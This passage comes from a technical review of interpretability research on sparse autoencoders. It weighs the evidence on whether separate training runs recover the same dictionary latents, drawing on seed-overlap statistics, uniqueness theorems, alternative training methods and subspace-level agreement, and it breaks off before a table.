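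A dictionary may therefore still be changing after its reconstruction curve flattens. The SAEs behind the 42% figure were trained on 8 billion tokens, and their upper hump is far above chance, so they were well past this early stage. Even so, more training might have raised the figure.

### No canonical dictionary at any width

The seed is only one of the choices that affect a dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) mainly studied width. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there is only one such set), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (its members do not break down into simpler ones). The seed experiments bear on uniqueness. Leask and colleagues devised separate tests for completeness and atomicity.

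The test for completeness, called stitching, adds a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measures the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and Leask and colleagues call it novel. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented the same information, and the added latent duplicates it. On GPT-2 small, latents whose max cosine with the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 tended to reduce the error. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in an SAE half its size. Adding the low-similarity latents to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%.

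One of the novel latents responds to the phrase "make sure". Its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. On text where this latent fires, the smaller SAE's error rises from 2.70 to 3.29, twice the increase in the larger SAE.

An SAE with 768 latents will naturally miss some features, but a wider SAE doesn't simply add the missing ones to the old list. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could use six latents, one for each colour and each shape, so two would fire for a blue square. A larger one could use nine latents, one for each combination, with only one firing at a time. Training rewards sparsity, so it favours the second dictionary even though the first contains the simpler parts.

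To see whether this happens in real SAEs, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance of the decoder directions, whereas the best four of 2,304 random directions would capture only about 5% of a random direction's squared length in GPT-2's 768 dimensions. A dictionary fitted to random directions would do better, but probably not well enough to reach 55%. Many latents in the large SAE therefore seem to be compounds, though 45% of the variance remains unexplained.

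These results support the view that no single width is correct, and Leask and colleagues advise trying several and choosing whichever suits the task. The results do not show that runs with different seeds learn different features. When Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 SAEs of equal size, 94% of the latents had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.7. Paulo and Belrose attribute the difference from their own results to smaller dictionaries and the use of ReLU instead of TopK. The 94% figure also comes from an easier test, which compares only decoder directions and allows several latents to share a counterpart. The next section covers the disagreement over TopK.

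### Equal performance from different latents

Ghosh and colleagues tested whether SAEs that perform equally well have learned the same features. They used their SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens, which differ from the 500-million-token reference only in the amount of training data.

On Qwen3 8B, replacing the model's activations with the reconstruction from a BatchTopK SAE with about 65,000 latents, trained on 5 million tokens, preserved 98.4% of next-token performance, compared with 98.9% for the reference. Both figures are measured against deleting the activations. The SAE with less data did better than the reference on a test of whether a single latent can detect a known concept (0.703 against 0.669). Yet in the matching experiment, the 5-million-token BatchTopK SAE shared only 1.1% of its latents with the reference. With 50 million tokens, it shared 18.2%.

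On Gemma 2 2B, however, small differences in reconstruction were statistically significant at some budgets, and several other scores rose and fell with no clear trend. But performance was a poor predictor of whether the latents would reappear in another run. Ghosh and colleagues recommend checking reproducibility directly whenever a study treats individual latents as scientific objects.

They also prove that, as data grow, an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of the data will converge to the same latents as one trained on all of it, if training approaches the best possible loss and all the dictionaries that achieve this loss are the same apart from the order of their latents. The many local optima that Paulo and Belrose describe would break the first condition. If several different dictionaries were equally good, the second would fail, and no amount of data would guarantee agreement. The experiment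 can't show whether disagreement comes from local optima, several equally good dictionaries, or too little data. It also doesn't test the effect of different seeds, and some of its low percentages come from SAEs trained on very little text.

### What the low overlap means

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space", not an exhaustive list of the features a model really uses. They compare feature discovery to dividing a space into categories, which can themselves be divided. Different divisions can be useful for different purposes, and none has to be the correct one.

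This view is well supported as a statement about the output of a single SAE. It doesn't follow that the model has no fixed set of features. If training gets stuck in local optima, a unique best dictionary could exist and every run could miss it. Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist.

If each run finds only some of the useful latents, one could combine several runs. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does this and reports better performance on standard SAE measures and in applications. But the method amounts to joining the dictionaries, so the combined SAE has many more latents, and some of the gain may come from size alone.

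The main objection to this view is that a low shared fraction may exaggerate the disagreement. Part of the problem is the cutoff. Ghosh and colleagues report how the shared fraction changes with the cutoff for SAEs trained on 50 million tokens and compared with the 500-million-token reference:

| Model and SAE type | Cosines at least 0.3 | At least 0.5 | At least 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M, ReLU | 65.9% | 42.5% | 32.2% |
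| Pythia 160M, BatchTopK | 61.6% | 38.1% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3 8B, ReLU | 61.7% | 41.4% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3 8B, BatchTopK | 72.8% | 49.5% | 18.2% |

For the BatchTopK SAE on Qwen3 8B, lowering the cutoff from 0.7 to 0.5 raises the result from under a fifth to about half. The right cutoff may also depend on the SAE. In the stitching experiments, a cutoff of 0.7 separated novel from redundant latents on GPT-2, but on Gemma 2 2B the cutoff was about 0.4. Paulo and Belrose chose 0.7 by looking at SAEs on Pythia. If the SAEs on Llama behave more like those on Gemma, the 30% figure is too low.

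The cutoff can't explain all of the unmatched latents. When EleutherAI dropped it and checked only whether the two matchings agreed, the matchings still disagreed on more than 30% of the latents in a pair of 131,000-latent SAEs trained on Pythia 160M.

Another part of the objection is that the missing latents may hardly matter. The shared fraction counts every latent equally, however often it fires. If shared latents fired three times as often as orphans, for instance, the 42% that are shared would account for about 68% of all activations. Paulo and Belrose found that the latents that fire most often recur in all nine runs and the rarest appear in only one, although some orphans also fire often. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction or prediction. In January 2025, Paulo and Belrose wrote that close to 60% of learned features might depend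 on the seed, a sentence they left out of the 2026 conference version.

How much this weakens their case depends on what the dictionary is for. A rare latent makes little difference to reconstructing activations, but it may be exactly what a researcher needs when the aim is a complete list of features. For example, a latent for Supreme Court citations only slightly reduces the average reconstruction error because most text contains no such citations, yet someone studying how a model handles case law would want to know that it was missing.

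## The view that consistent dictionaries are attainable

Paulo and Belrose measured how much their own SAEs differed between seeds, which leaves open whether another recipe would be more consistent. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) argue that it would in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, the published version of their 2025 position paper. They want researchers to report consistency between runs alongside reconstruction and sparsity. This applies mainly to people who design new types of SAE, run benchmarks or release dictionaries for others to reuse. Someone studying one model with an existing recipe may reasonably prefer to use the compute for longer training. They answer the objection that a dictionary is only a pragmatic way of dividing up the space by arguing that it becomes much more useful to science if its parts stay the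 same.

### When only one dictionary fits

An SAE has more directions than dimensions, so there are usually infinitely many ways to write a vector as a weighted sum of them. Requiring the sum to be sparse can leave only one. A dictionary satisfies the *spark condition* at sparsity *k* if two different combinations of at most *k* directions never add up to the same vector. Three directions in a plane, at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, satisfy it for *k* = 1, because no two of them lie on the same line. They fail for *k* = 2, because the middle direction is a weighted sum of the other two. In general, every set of 2*k* directions must be linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. This is possible only if 2*k* is at most the number of dimensions.

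Song and colleagues adapt a uniqueness theorem that Hillar and Sommer published in 2015. The theorem applies to two dictionaries that satisfy the spark condition and reproduce the same data exactly, with at most *k* active latents per data point. If the data contain enough different combinations of latents, the two dictionaries must be identical apart from the order, length and sign of their directions, so two perfectly trained runs would have to agree.

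Real training falls short of this. A TopK SAE limits every token to *k* latents, so that assumption holds by construction (ReLU SAEs have no such limit, so the argument doesn't cover them). But reconstruction is never perfect. On Pythia 160M, Choi and colleagues' new method still leaves about 7% of the variance unexplained with 110 latents active.

The data requirement is further out of reach. For a dictionary of *n* latents, the theorem uses a set of

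$$k\binom{n}{k}^2$$

data points. With 16,384 latents and *k* = 20, this is about 10<sup>133</sup>, while Song and colleagues train on 500 million tokens. Far fewer points may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't promise it, and nobody can check from a finite sample whether the data contain the right combinations.

The encoder causes another difficulty. Song and colleagues prove that the spark condition follows from a "round-trip" property, which means that encoding the vector produced by any combination of *k* latents returns the same combination. If two combinations gave the same vector, the encoder could return only one of them. But an ordinary SAE encoder can't exactly satisfy this property if *k* is at least 2 and there are more latents than dimensions. When latents *i* and *j* are both active, the encoder must output the correct strength for *i* whatever the strength of *j*,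 so encoder row *i* has to be perpendicular to direction *j*. This must hold for every pair, and in *d* dimensions at most *d* latents can satisfy it. The spark condition can still hold, but an SAE with a single linear encoding step can't also reconstruct every sparse combination perfectly.

In 2025, Song and colleagues wrote that TopK training "directly optimizes for the mathematical prerequisites" of the theorem. The 2026 version offers a more defensible reading, which requires only an approximate round trip and treats a high PW-MCC on a real model as evidence of approximate consistency, not as a guarantee.

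### A test with known directions

Song and colleagues used artificial data to test whether training finds the right dictionary when one exists. They drew 16 random directions in eight dimensions and made 50,000 data points, each a mix of three of those directions with random strengths. They then trained SAEs with 16 latents and compared each learned dictionary with the true one, using the same formula as PW-MCC. The TopK SAE scored 0.97, and the standard SAE, which uses ReLU and an L1 penalty, scored 0.63.

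These two numbers measure recovery of the true directions, not agreement between runs. But across five seeds, PW-MCC rose and fell with recovery during training and ended at similar values. This is the main reason to use it as a stand-in for recovery when the true directions are unknown. The data set specified by the theorem would need about 940,000 points here, but TopK did well with far fewer.

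The comparison may overstate TopK's advantage, because its *k* matched the true number of active directions. The standard SAE reached 0.72 during training before declining to 0.63, so part of the gap depends on when training stops. The strengths were also Gaussian, so half of them were negative. A ReLU latent can't take a negative value, so a ReLU SAE would need two latents for each direction, and this one had only one. The TopK encoder in Song and colleagues' proof keeps negative values, which would be an advantage if the tested version did the same. They report no chance level for this test, and in eight dimensions that level is far from zero.

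When the number of latents does not match the number of true directions, agreement between runs is lower than recovery of the true directions. With 160 latents for 80 true directions, recovery was 0.95 but PW-MCC was only 0.77, because there were several good versions of the same direction and different runs learned different ones. With 80 latents for 800 true directions, recovery fell to 0.75 and PW-MCC to 0.60, because there were too few latents to represent most of the directions.

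Language models probably resemble the second case, except that some features are much more common than others. Song and colleagues imitated this by sorting the true directions into clusters and making some clusters more frequent. The SAE gave the frequent clusters disproportionately many latents. In one experiment, a cluster that appeared twice as often received about 2.5 times as many latents. Rare features should therefore be less consistent between runs.

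### Seven types of SAE on two language models

Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia 160M and compared three seeds. For Gemma 2 2B, they used 65,536 latents and two seeds. Besides the SAE types already mentioned, they included JumpReLU, which learns a firing threshold for each latent; Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size; and P-Anneal, which gradually brings the sparsity penalty closer to a count of active latents.

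| SAE type | PW-MCC, Pythia 160M | PW-MCC, Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Matryoshka | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| P-Anneal | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Standard ReLU | 0.47 | 0.57 |

TopK scores about 0.80 on both models. The rest of the ranking is less consistent, since JumpReLU is near the bottom on one model and tied for second on the other.

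These are also best-case scores. Song and colleagues tried six sparsity settings for each type and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC. On Pythia, that was *k* = 20 for TopK, the smallest value they tried. They warn that high consistency with poor reconstruction may mean that *k* is too low, so that every run finds the same incomplete set of features. Choosing the setting by PW-MCC alone could therefore select a *k* that is too low.

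Common latents were more consistent, as expected from the artificial data. For the TopK SAE on Pythia, matched latents that fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens had an average cosine of 0.51. The largest group, which fired between 54 and about 1,200 times, averaged 0.84, and the 33 most frequent latents averaged 0.96. However, the lowest band contained only 127 latents.

Song and colleagues also checked whether similar directions had similar meanings. GPT-4.1 wrote an explanation for each latent from the ten passages that activated it most, then rated the similarity of the two explanations in a matched pair from 1 to 10. Pairs with cosines below about 0.11 averaged 1.7. Pairs above 0.58, which made up 83% of the total, averaged 8.3. The ratings rose steeply with cosine, though each average comes from only 20 pairs.

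There were exceptions at intermediate cosine values. Two latents that both responded to the word "yellow" had a cosine between 0.34 and 0.58, so a cutoff of 0.7 would have counted them as different. A direction-based score can evidently miss a feature that both runs found.

Song and colleagues give no chance level for the language models either, though random directions in Pythia's 768 dimensions fall far below 0.8. A stricter baseline, such as a trained control, would be more informative.

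### Replacing the encoder

If a linear encoder can't recover the right strengths, the decoder learns from faulty ones. Choi and colleagues suspected that this makes runs diverge. Their method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), drops the encoder and works out the activations separately for each input by solving

$$\min_{z \ge 0}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|x - W_{dec}\,z - b\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1.$$

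In the language and vision experiments, they approximate the solution by taking repeated small steps. The L1 penalty makes the activations too small, so before updating the decoder they keep the same active latents and re-estimate their strengths without the penalty. They also add a penalty when latents that fire together point in similar directions.

A test on artificial data in 768 dimensions supports the diagnosis. A TopK SAE recovered 3,072 equally common directions almost perfectly, with an average cosine of 0.98, but explained only 81% of the variance. Keeping the dictionary fixed and solving for the activations afterwards raised this to 92%. When the SAE had learned a poor dictionary, better activations hardly helped, so the correction has to happen during training. ConSDL recovered both directions and activations almost perfectly in all 16 artificial settings, including many where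 ordinary SAEs failed.

Results on real activations are good but less dramatic. Choi and colleagues trained on two vision models and two language models, at three widths and three sparsity levels each. ConSDL's average matched cosine between seeds was 0.84, which is 17.6% above the average of six SAE types but only 1.9% above the strongest. Matryoshka SAEs, at 0.53, lower the SAE average; without them, ConSDL's lead over it would be about 12%. On Pythia 160M, the strongest SAE type scored slightly higher than ConSDL.

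In that rival, MP-SAE, 24% of latents were dead or near-copies of others, compared with almost none in ConSDL, and near-copies inflate a matched cosine score. ConSDL also had a clearer lead on whether matched latents fired on the same inputs, scoring 0.78, which was 13.3% above the best alternative. This is a better argument for the method than the 17.6%.

The re-estimation step seems to be essential on language models. With a dictionary of 12,288 latents on Pythia, solving for the activations without this step left 9,767 latents dead and gave a matched cosine of 0.29. Adding the step eliminated the dead latents and raised the score to 0.84. Then adding the penalty on similar latents removed thousands of near-copies but lowered the score to 0.81, so choosing a method by agreement score alone would have excluded the penalty.

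One detail of the comparison favours ConSDL. For ConSDL and the ReLU SAE, Choi and colleagues chose among settings near the target sparsity by the product of the matched cosine and the share of usable latents, while the TopK types used the target *k*. At the largest width on Pythia, ConSDL takes about ten times as long per token to train as a TopK SAE, and about 22 times as long to compute activations afterwards. Choi and colleagues report these consistency averages without a chance level.

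### Penalizing large weights

An approach that takes less compute is to add a penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights, as Jedryszek and Crook did for handwritten digits. They also tried it on TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents, trained on the small language model Pythia 70M. Since every decoder column has unit length, the penalty can shrink only the encoder.

With the penalty, the share of live latents that recurred under the strict encoder-and-decoder test rose from under 2% to about 35%, and the average max cosine rose from at most 0.32 to about 0.7. But the penalty also killed around 90% of the dictionary. At *k* = 40, only 1,699 latents were still alive, and 35% of those is about 600. Without the penalty, 2% of 16,384 would be about 330. The number of shared latents therefore grew much less than the percentage did, and most of the change came from removing latents that didn't match.

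Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty mainly selects a suitable dictionary size, and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn similar features. They didn't train one, though it is the obvious control. Paulo and Belrose found that smaller dictionaries tend to agree more anyway. The starting point was also unusually poor, since Paulo and Belrose reached 42% without such a penalty in a similar test on Pythia 160M.

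The surviving latents also looked better for steering. Among latents with a valid explanation, the success rate rose from 6.3% in the ordinary SAE to 13.0% in the penalized one. However, 115 of the 300 latents sampled from the penalized SAE had no valid explanation, compared with none from the ordinary one. Counting those 115 as failures would lower the penalized SAE's rate to 8.0%. Jedryszek and Crook give a chance level for how close the directions within a single dictionary are to perpendicular, but not for agreement between seeds.

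### Is TopK more consistent or less?

Song and colleagues rank TopK first, but Paulo and Belrose find on GPT-2 that ReLU SAEs overlap more. Gerasimov and colleagues also find TopK less consistent, in a comparison of SAE types that the next section covers. The studies differ in what they hold fixed and what they count.

| Study | Sparsity | Score | TopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, Pythia 160M | Most consistent setting for each type | PW-MCC | 0.82 | 0.47 |
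| Song and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B | Most consistent setting for each type | PW-MCC | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Choi and colleagues, four models | Matched | Average matched cosine | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Paulo and Belrose, GPT-2 | Matched | Shared latents | Lower | Higher |

Width alone probably doesn't explain the reversal, because Song and colleagues find TopK ahead with both 16,384 and 65,536 latents. Sparsity is a better candidate. Paulo and Belrose found that TopK runs agree less as *k* rises, and Song and colleagues got their best result on Pythia with the lowest *k* they tried. TopK no longer leads when sparsity is matched.

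Dead latents probably also contribute. Song and colleagues' standard SAE had many of them, and PW-MCC includes their leftover directions in the average. Suppose 40% of latents were dead, with matched cosines of 0.1, while the rest matched at 0.8. The average would be 0.52, not far from the scores in the table, even though the working latents agreed well. A ReLU recipe that keeps more latents alive could score much higher.

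The choice between an average and a cutoff can also reverse the order. Ghosh and colleagues found that on Qwen3 8B, BatchTopK had more moderate matches than ReLU but fewer close ones.

Reconstruction quality is harder to assess. Song and colleagues say that SAE types with similar reconstruction can differ widely in PW-MCC, but they chose the settings in their table for consistency, not for equal reconstruction. Choi and colleagues kept sparsity similar across methods and found broadly similar reconstruction. In their comparison, TopK and ReLU scored about the same.

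The data themselves may matter most. Choi and colleagues' artificial tests show how well each type recovered the true directions:

| True directions | How common they are | ReLU | TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | Equally common | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 9,216 | Equally common | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| 3,072 | Very unequal | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| 9,216 | Very unequal | 0.18 | 0.45 |

ReLU did far better with many equally common directions, and TopK did better when a few were very common and most were rare, so neither is more reliable in general. Real activations surely have unequal frequencies, which would favour TopK, but no one knows how many directions they contain or whether they fit this model. Song and colleagues limit their claim to consistency as PW-MCC measures it, and say that TopK need not be best in other respects.

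### Agreement without correctness

Agreement between two dictionaries is easy to produce. If every run had to use the same fixed list of arbitrary directions, PW-MCC would be 1, and the directions would carry no information about the model. Constraints used in practice are milder, but some raise agreement partly in the same way. Archetypal SAEs, for example, build their directions from data points, and runs that start from the same weights already agree before training begins.

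Some evidence suggests that agreement usually goes with correctness. Across Choi and colleagues' artificial tests, cross-seed agreement correlated with recovery of the ground truth at 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for activations. But the data in those tests were sparse sums of fixed directions, so a correct dictionary existed. If a language model represents some concepts in another way, every run could make the same mistake, and their agreement would still be high.

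Choosing a training recipe for its agreement score could also push rare features out of the dictionary. Pruning, as with the weight penalty, can raise the percentage of shared latents while leaving far fewer latents overall. Song and colleagues warn that features for minority groups or languages with little training data may be less consistent, and that researchers might therefore overlook them.

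## The view that runs agree on subspaces, not on single features

A latent without a close counterpart looks like something the other run missed. But the other run may have covered the same part of activation space with different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues argue that this is often what happens with unstable latents, which on their account span much the same subspace in every run. (A subspace is everything one can reach by adding up multiples of some given directions, such as a line or a plane through the origin.)

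### Different axes for the same plane

Suppose a model uses a plane to represent some property, and its activations spread evenly around that plane. Run A learns three directions, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Run B learns three others, at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Every point in the plane lies between two neighbouring directions of either run, so both runs can reconstruct it exactly with at most two active latents, and neither dictionary is better. But the closest directions from the two runs are 60 degrees apart, a cosine of 0.5. With a cutoff of 0.7, the runs share no latents, although they cover the same plane.

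The ambiguity depends on the data. If the activations clustered along three directions, a dictionary containing those directions would usually need one active latent instead of two, and a sparse training objective would favour it. The uniqueness theorem from the previous section does not remove the ambiguity, because three directions in a plane fail its spark condition at *k* = 2.

The idea is older than SAEs. *Convergent Learning* reported in 2015 that image networks trained from different starting weights learned some of the same low-dimensional subspaces but not the same units within them. It suggested, for instance, that one network might use six filters to span a subspace for human faces while another used five. One-to-one matching would then pair the sixth filter with an almost unrelated one. However, *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) compared the subspaces that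 groups of neurons span in separately initialized networks and found little similarity in most convolutional layers.

### Ninety-six runs of one recipe

For their main experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. The residual stream is the running total to which each layer adds its output. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with 64 active per token, and was trained on a billion tokens of web text.

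Latents reappeared in another run with an average probability of about 0.75, so roughly a quarter of a run's latents have no close counterpart in a typical second run. About 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable. An appendix gives 45% and 8% for the same layer and dictionary size, so these shares are uncertain by several points.

The remaining 38% of latents are in neither the stable nor the unstable group. For the overall average to be 0.75, they must reappear about 60% of the time, so they account for more than half of the failed matches between two runs. The subspace comparisons cover only the other two groups, so they leave out much of the disagreement.

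Unstable latents fire less often than stable ones, on 0.18% of tokens on average against 0.44%, and respond to more superficial features of the text. In explanations written by a language model, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of those for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%. A typical unstable latent responds to words that start with "Tor", and a typical stable one to "so as to" and similar phrases expressing purpose. GPT-5 sorted 100 latents into the two groups with 88% accuracy from the explanations alone.

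Gerasimov and colleagues also tested how much each group matters by setting some latents to zero. Because unstable latents fire less, the researchers removed four of them for every stable one. At the average firing rates, this deletes about 1.6 times as many activations from the unstable group. Removing unstable latents still reduced explained variance only slightly, and when the reconstruction replaced the model's real activations, it did little harm to the model's next-token predictions. Removing stable latents did far more damage.

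### How much space the unstable latents occupy

If unstable latents are different choices of axes within a shared subspace, they should occupy fewer dimensions than other latents, and those dimensions should be the same in every run.

To measure the number of dimensions, Gerasimov and colleagues use the effective rank. They take the decoder directions in a group and compute their singular values σ<sub>*i*</sub>, which measure how far the group extends along each of its main axes. Then

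$$\mathrm{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

A group that extends equally along *m* axes and not at all along the others has an effective rank of *m*. For groups of equal size, the results as a share of GPT-2's 768 dimensions were:

| Reappearance probability | Effective rank / 768 |
|---|---|
| At most 0.01 | 0.587 |
| At most 0.05 | 0.649 |
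| At least 0.95 | 0.808 |
| At least 0.99 | 0.804 |

Even a set of 768 random directions in 768 dimensions would score only about 0.80, because chance makes its singular values uneven, and a smaller set would score less. The gap between the two groups is therefore more informative than either figure alone. The unstable latents occupy less of the space, but their scores of 0.59 to 0.65 still correspond to about 450 to 500 dimensions.

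In a second test, Gerasimov and colleagues checked whether unstable latents lie in the same place in each run by training a linear classifier to identify them from their decoder directions. Its F1 score, a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, was between 0.67 and 0.73, depending on the definition of "unstable", and it did almost as well on runs not used in training. If 10% of latents are unstable, labelling every latent as unstable would score 0.18. This is good evidence that unstable latents share a recognizable location across runs. But the classifier has a single flat boundary, and two groups of latents can lie on the same side of a boundary without spanning the same subspace.

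The third test addresses the subspace itself. Let the matrix *X*<sup>(*s*)</sup> hold the directions of the unstable latents in run *s*, and let *P*<sub>*r*</sub><sup>(*a*)</sup> project onto the *r* main axes of the unstable latents in run *a*. The share of run *s* that those axes capture is

$$\mathrm{EV}^{(a\to s)}(r) = \frac{\|P_r^{(a)}X^{(s)}\|_F^2}{\|X^{(s)}\|_F^2},$$

where ‖·‖<sub>*F*</sub>² is the sum of the squares of all the entries. Averaged over pairs of runs, the axes from one run came close to capturing as much of another run's unstable latents as that run's own axes did. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as their main evidence that the subspace is reproducible.

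### What a random subspace would capture

A subspace that fills much of the space will capture a lot of anything. Take a vector of length 1 in *d* dimensions and measure it along *d* perpendicular axes. Its squared components add up to 1. If the axes point in random directions, each component has the same expected square, 1/*d*, so a random *r*-dimensional subspace captures

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|P_r v\|^2 = \frac{r}{d}$$

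of the squared length on average. The same fraction holds for the total squared length of any fixed collection of vectors. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, measure how much of a model's training gradient falls within the subspace for a concept, and they divide each result by this chance level before interpreting it.

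In GPT-2, a random subspace of 461 dimensions would capture 60% of the unstable latents from any run, so a perfect score at that rank would be only 1.67 times chance. A real score of 80% would be only halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

Much smaller subspaces give a clearer result. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compares four-dimensional subspaces from different subject areas in a space of 5,120 dimensions. The overlap expected by chance is 4/5,120, or 0.08%, and the measured overlap is 51%, about 657 times higher. For subspaces that span 60% of the dimensions, the overlap expected by chance is already 60%, so even complete overlap would be only about 1.7 times chance.

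The agreement in GPT-2 may still be more than chance. Fernandez, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Parameter Magnitudes and Hessian Eigenspaces at Scale using Sketched Methods*, simulated pairs of random subspaces and found that their overlap hardly varied around its average, so even a modest excess over *r*/*d* would be hard to explain by luck. But Gerasimov and colleagues do not report this excess for GPT-2. Their only random-subspace baseline is for a synthetic model. For the real SAEs, they compare the fit across runs with the fit within a run, which is the highest value possible at each rank. The closeness of the two curves is stronger evidence of agreement at low ranks, where chance overlap is low. With 77 axes, for instance, a random subspace would capture only 10%.

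Like random directions, a random subspace may be too weak a baseline because it ignores the shape of the data. A stricter test would measure how well the main axes of the *stable* latents in one run capture the unstable latents in another. If they did as well as the main axes of the unstable latents, the result would reflect the general shape of the data and not a special region for unstable latents.

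### A synthetic model with a known plane

To test whether shared subspaces can cause instability, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in unrestricted directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs recovered the first 80 almost perfectly in every run. The 20 in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25, although the subspaces that the runs learned for them were clearly more similar than random ones. The expected overlap between random planes is only about 6%, because a plane spans 2 of the 32 dimensions.

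The experiment shows that crowding features into a few dimensions is enough to make them unstable, but it fits the picture of freely chosen axes less well than it first appears to. A cutoff of 0.7 accepts any direction within about 46 degrees, so if every run had placed 20 latents at random angles in the plane, almost all of them would have matched by chance. The reappearance probability of 0.25 therefore suggests that each run put only a few latents in the plane, or that the latents also had components outside it.

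The 20 features could also be recovered from the data more accurately than the SAEs recovered them. Gerasimov and colleagues took data points on which exactly one unstable latent fired, subtracted the contributions of the other active latents, and clustered what remained. The cluster centres were noticeably closer to the true features than the SAE's own latents were. However, the method relied on knowing the number of features in the plane, which nobody knows for a real model.

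This model also differs greatly from GPT-2. With 64 active latents, the uniqueness theorem requires any 128 directions to be linearly independent. This is impossible in a plane but easy in 450 dimensions, so sharing a region that large does not make directions ambiguous. The explanation could still work if the region consisted of many small subspaces, each with its own arbitrary axes, but we cannot tell whether it does from the effective rank of all unstable latents together.

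### Concepts that need several dimensions

We have some reason to expect many small subspaces. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studies concepts whose values form a continuous shape, or manifold, in activation space. At layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, the days of the week lie around a circle, and colours form a curved surface. A circle spans two dimensions, even though a single angle gives a position on it. The model seems to use these shapes, because moving an activation along one, for example from Wednesday towards Thursday, changed the model's predictions smoothly.

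An SAE can represent a circle with a few latents that span its plane, or with many latents that each respond to a short arc. In both cases, the latents' directions could be placed differently and still represent the circle. Bhalla and colleagues argue that different seeds may therefore give "different but equally valid decompositions".

They trained five types of SAE and found a mixture of the two methods. Reconstructing a concept well took considerably more latents than the concept had dimensions, and the latents overlapped. When the concept was calendar years, some latents responded to the last digit, so they fired on one year in every ten, while others responded to the decade. If another run split the years between digits and decades slightly differently, individual latents would fail to match even though both SAEs represented the same years.

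Bhalla and colleagues then compared the SAEs with one another. Alignment was weak for decoder directions, only slightly better for activations on random text, and strong when they used only inputs from a single manifold. This is what one would expect if the SAEs share shapes but not latents. However, they compared different types of SAE, not different seeds. They also note that any SAE that reconstructs the activations well must preserve these shapes somehow. Good reconstruction alone would therefore produce part of the alignment, and a chance level would be needed to measure how much.

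Their work also suggests a sharper version of the GPT-2 test. Decoder cosine was poor at grouping latents from the same manifold, and co-firing patterns were much better. One could use these patterns to find the latents for a concept in each of two runs, then compare the two small subspaces. For three-dimensional subspaces in Llama's 4,096 dimensions, the chance overlap is below 0.1%, so real agreement would be easy to see.

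### Rebuilding a latent from another run

If two runs differ only in their axes, several latents from one run should together reproduce the effect of a latent found only in the other. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li tested this on SAEs for two image models. For each sampled latent, Li fitted a weighted sum of the contributions of all the latents in a second SAE, then checked whether removing this sum changed the image model's output in nearly the same way as removing the original latent.

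The fitted sums almost never worked for latents that had only a weak match in the second SAE. They succeeded for at most 11 pairs in any of the three settings, which contained 2,048, 1,222 and 544 weakly matched pairs. That is hard to reconcile with a simple change of axes.

This result doesn't rule out the subspace view, because the test used the same weights for every input. In the plane example, run A represents a point at 60 degrees with its directions at 0 and 120 degrees, while run B uses only its 60-degree direction. No fixed multiple of B's contribution equals the part that A's 0-degree latent adds, so two SAEs can cover the same plane and still fail the test. The earlier study of attribution graphs, which combined directions instead of contributions, had more success. The runs appear to share something beyond their matched latents, but there is no simple translation between their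 dictionaries.

### Longer training and other types of SAE

Longer training removes only some of the instability. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the training length from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share of latents fell at first, then levelled off near 8%, while the stable share kept rising more and more slowly. Longer training therefore helps latents of intermediate stability more than those that almost never recur.

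The unstable share also varies widely between models. For TopK SAEs, it ranged from 0.5% on a late layer of Gemma 2 2B to 47% on a middle layer of Pythia 160M. The effect of width was inconsistent. Going from 16,384 to 65,536 latents reduced the unstable share from 22% to 9% on layer 4 of GPT-2 but raised it from 6% to 47% on layer 7 of Pythia. This complicates Paulo and Belrose's finding that wider dictionaries agree less, although a wider dictionary also offers more candidate matches under the max-cosine rule used here.

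The type of SAE makes a large difference too. These results are for GPT-2, with 16,384 latents in each SAE:

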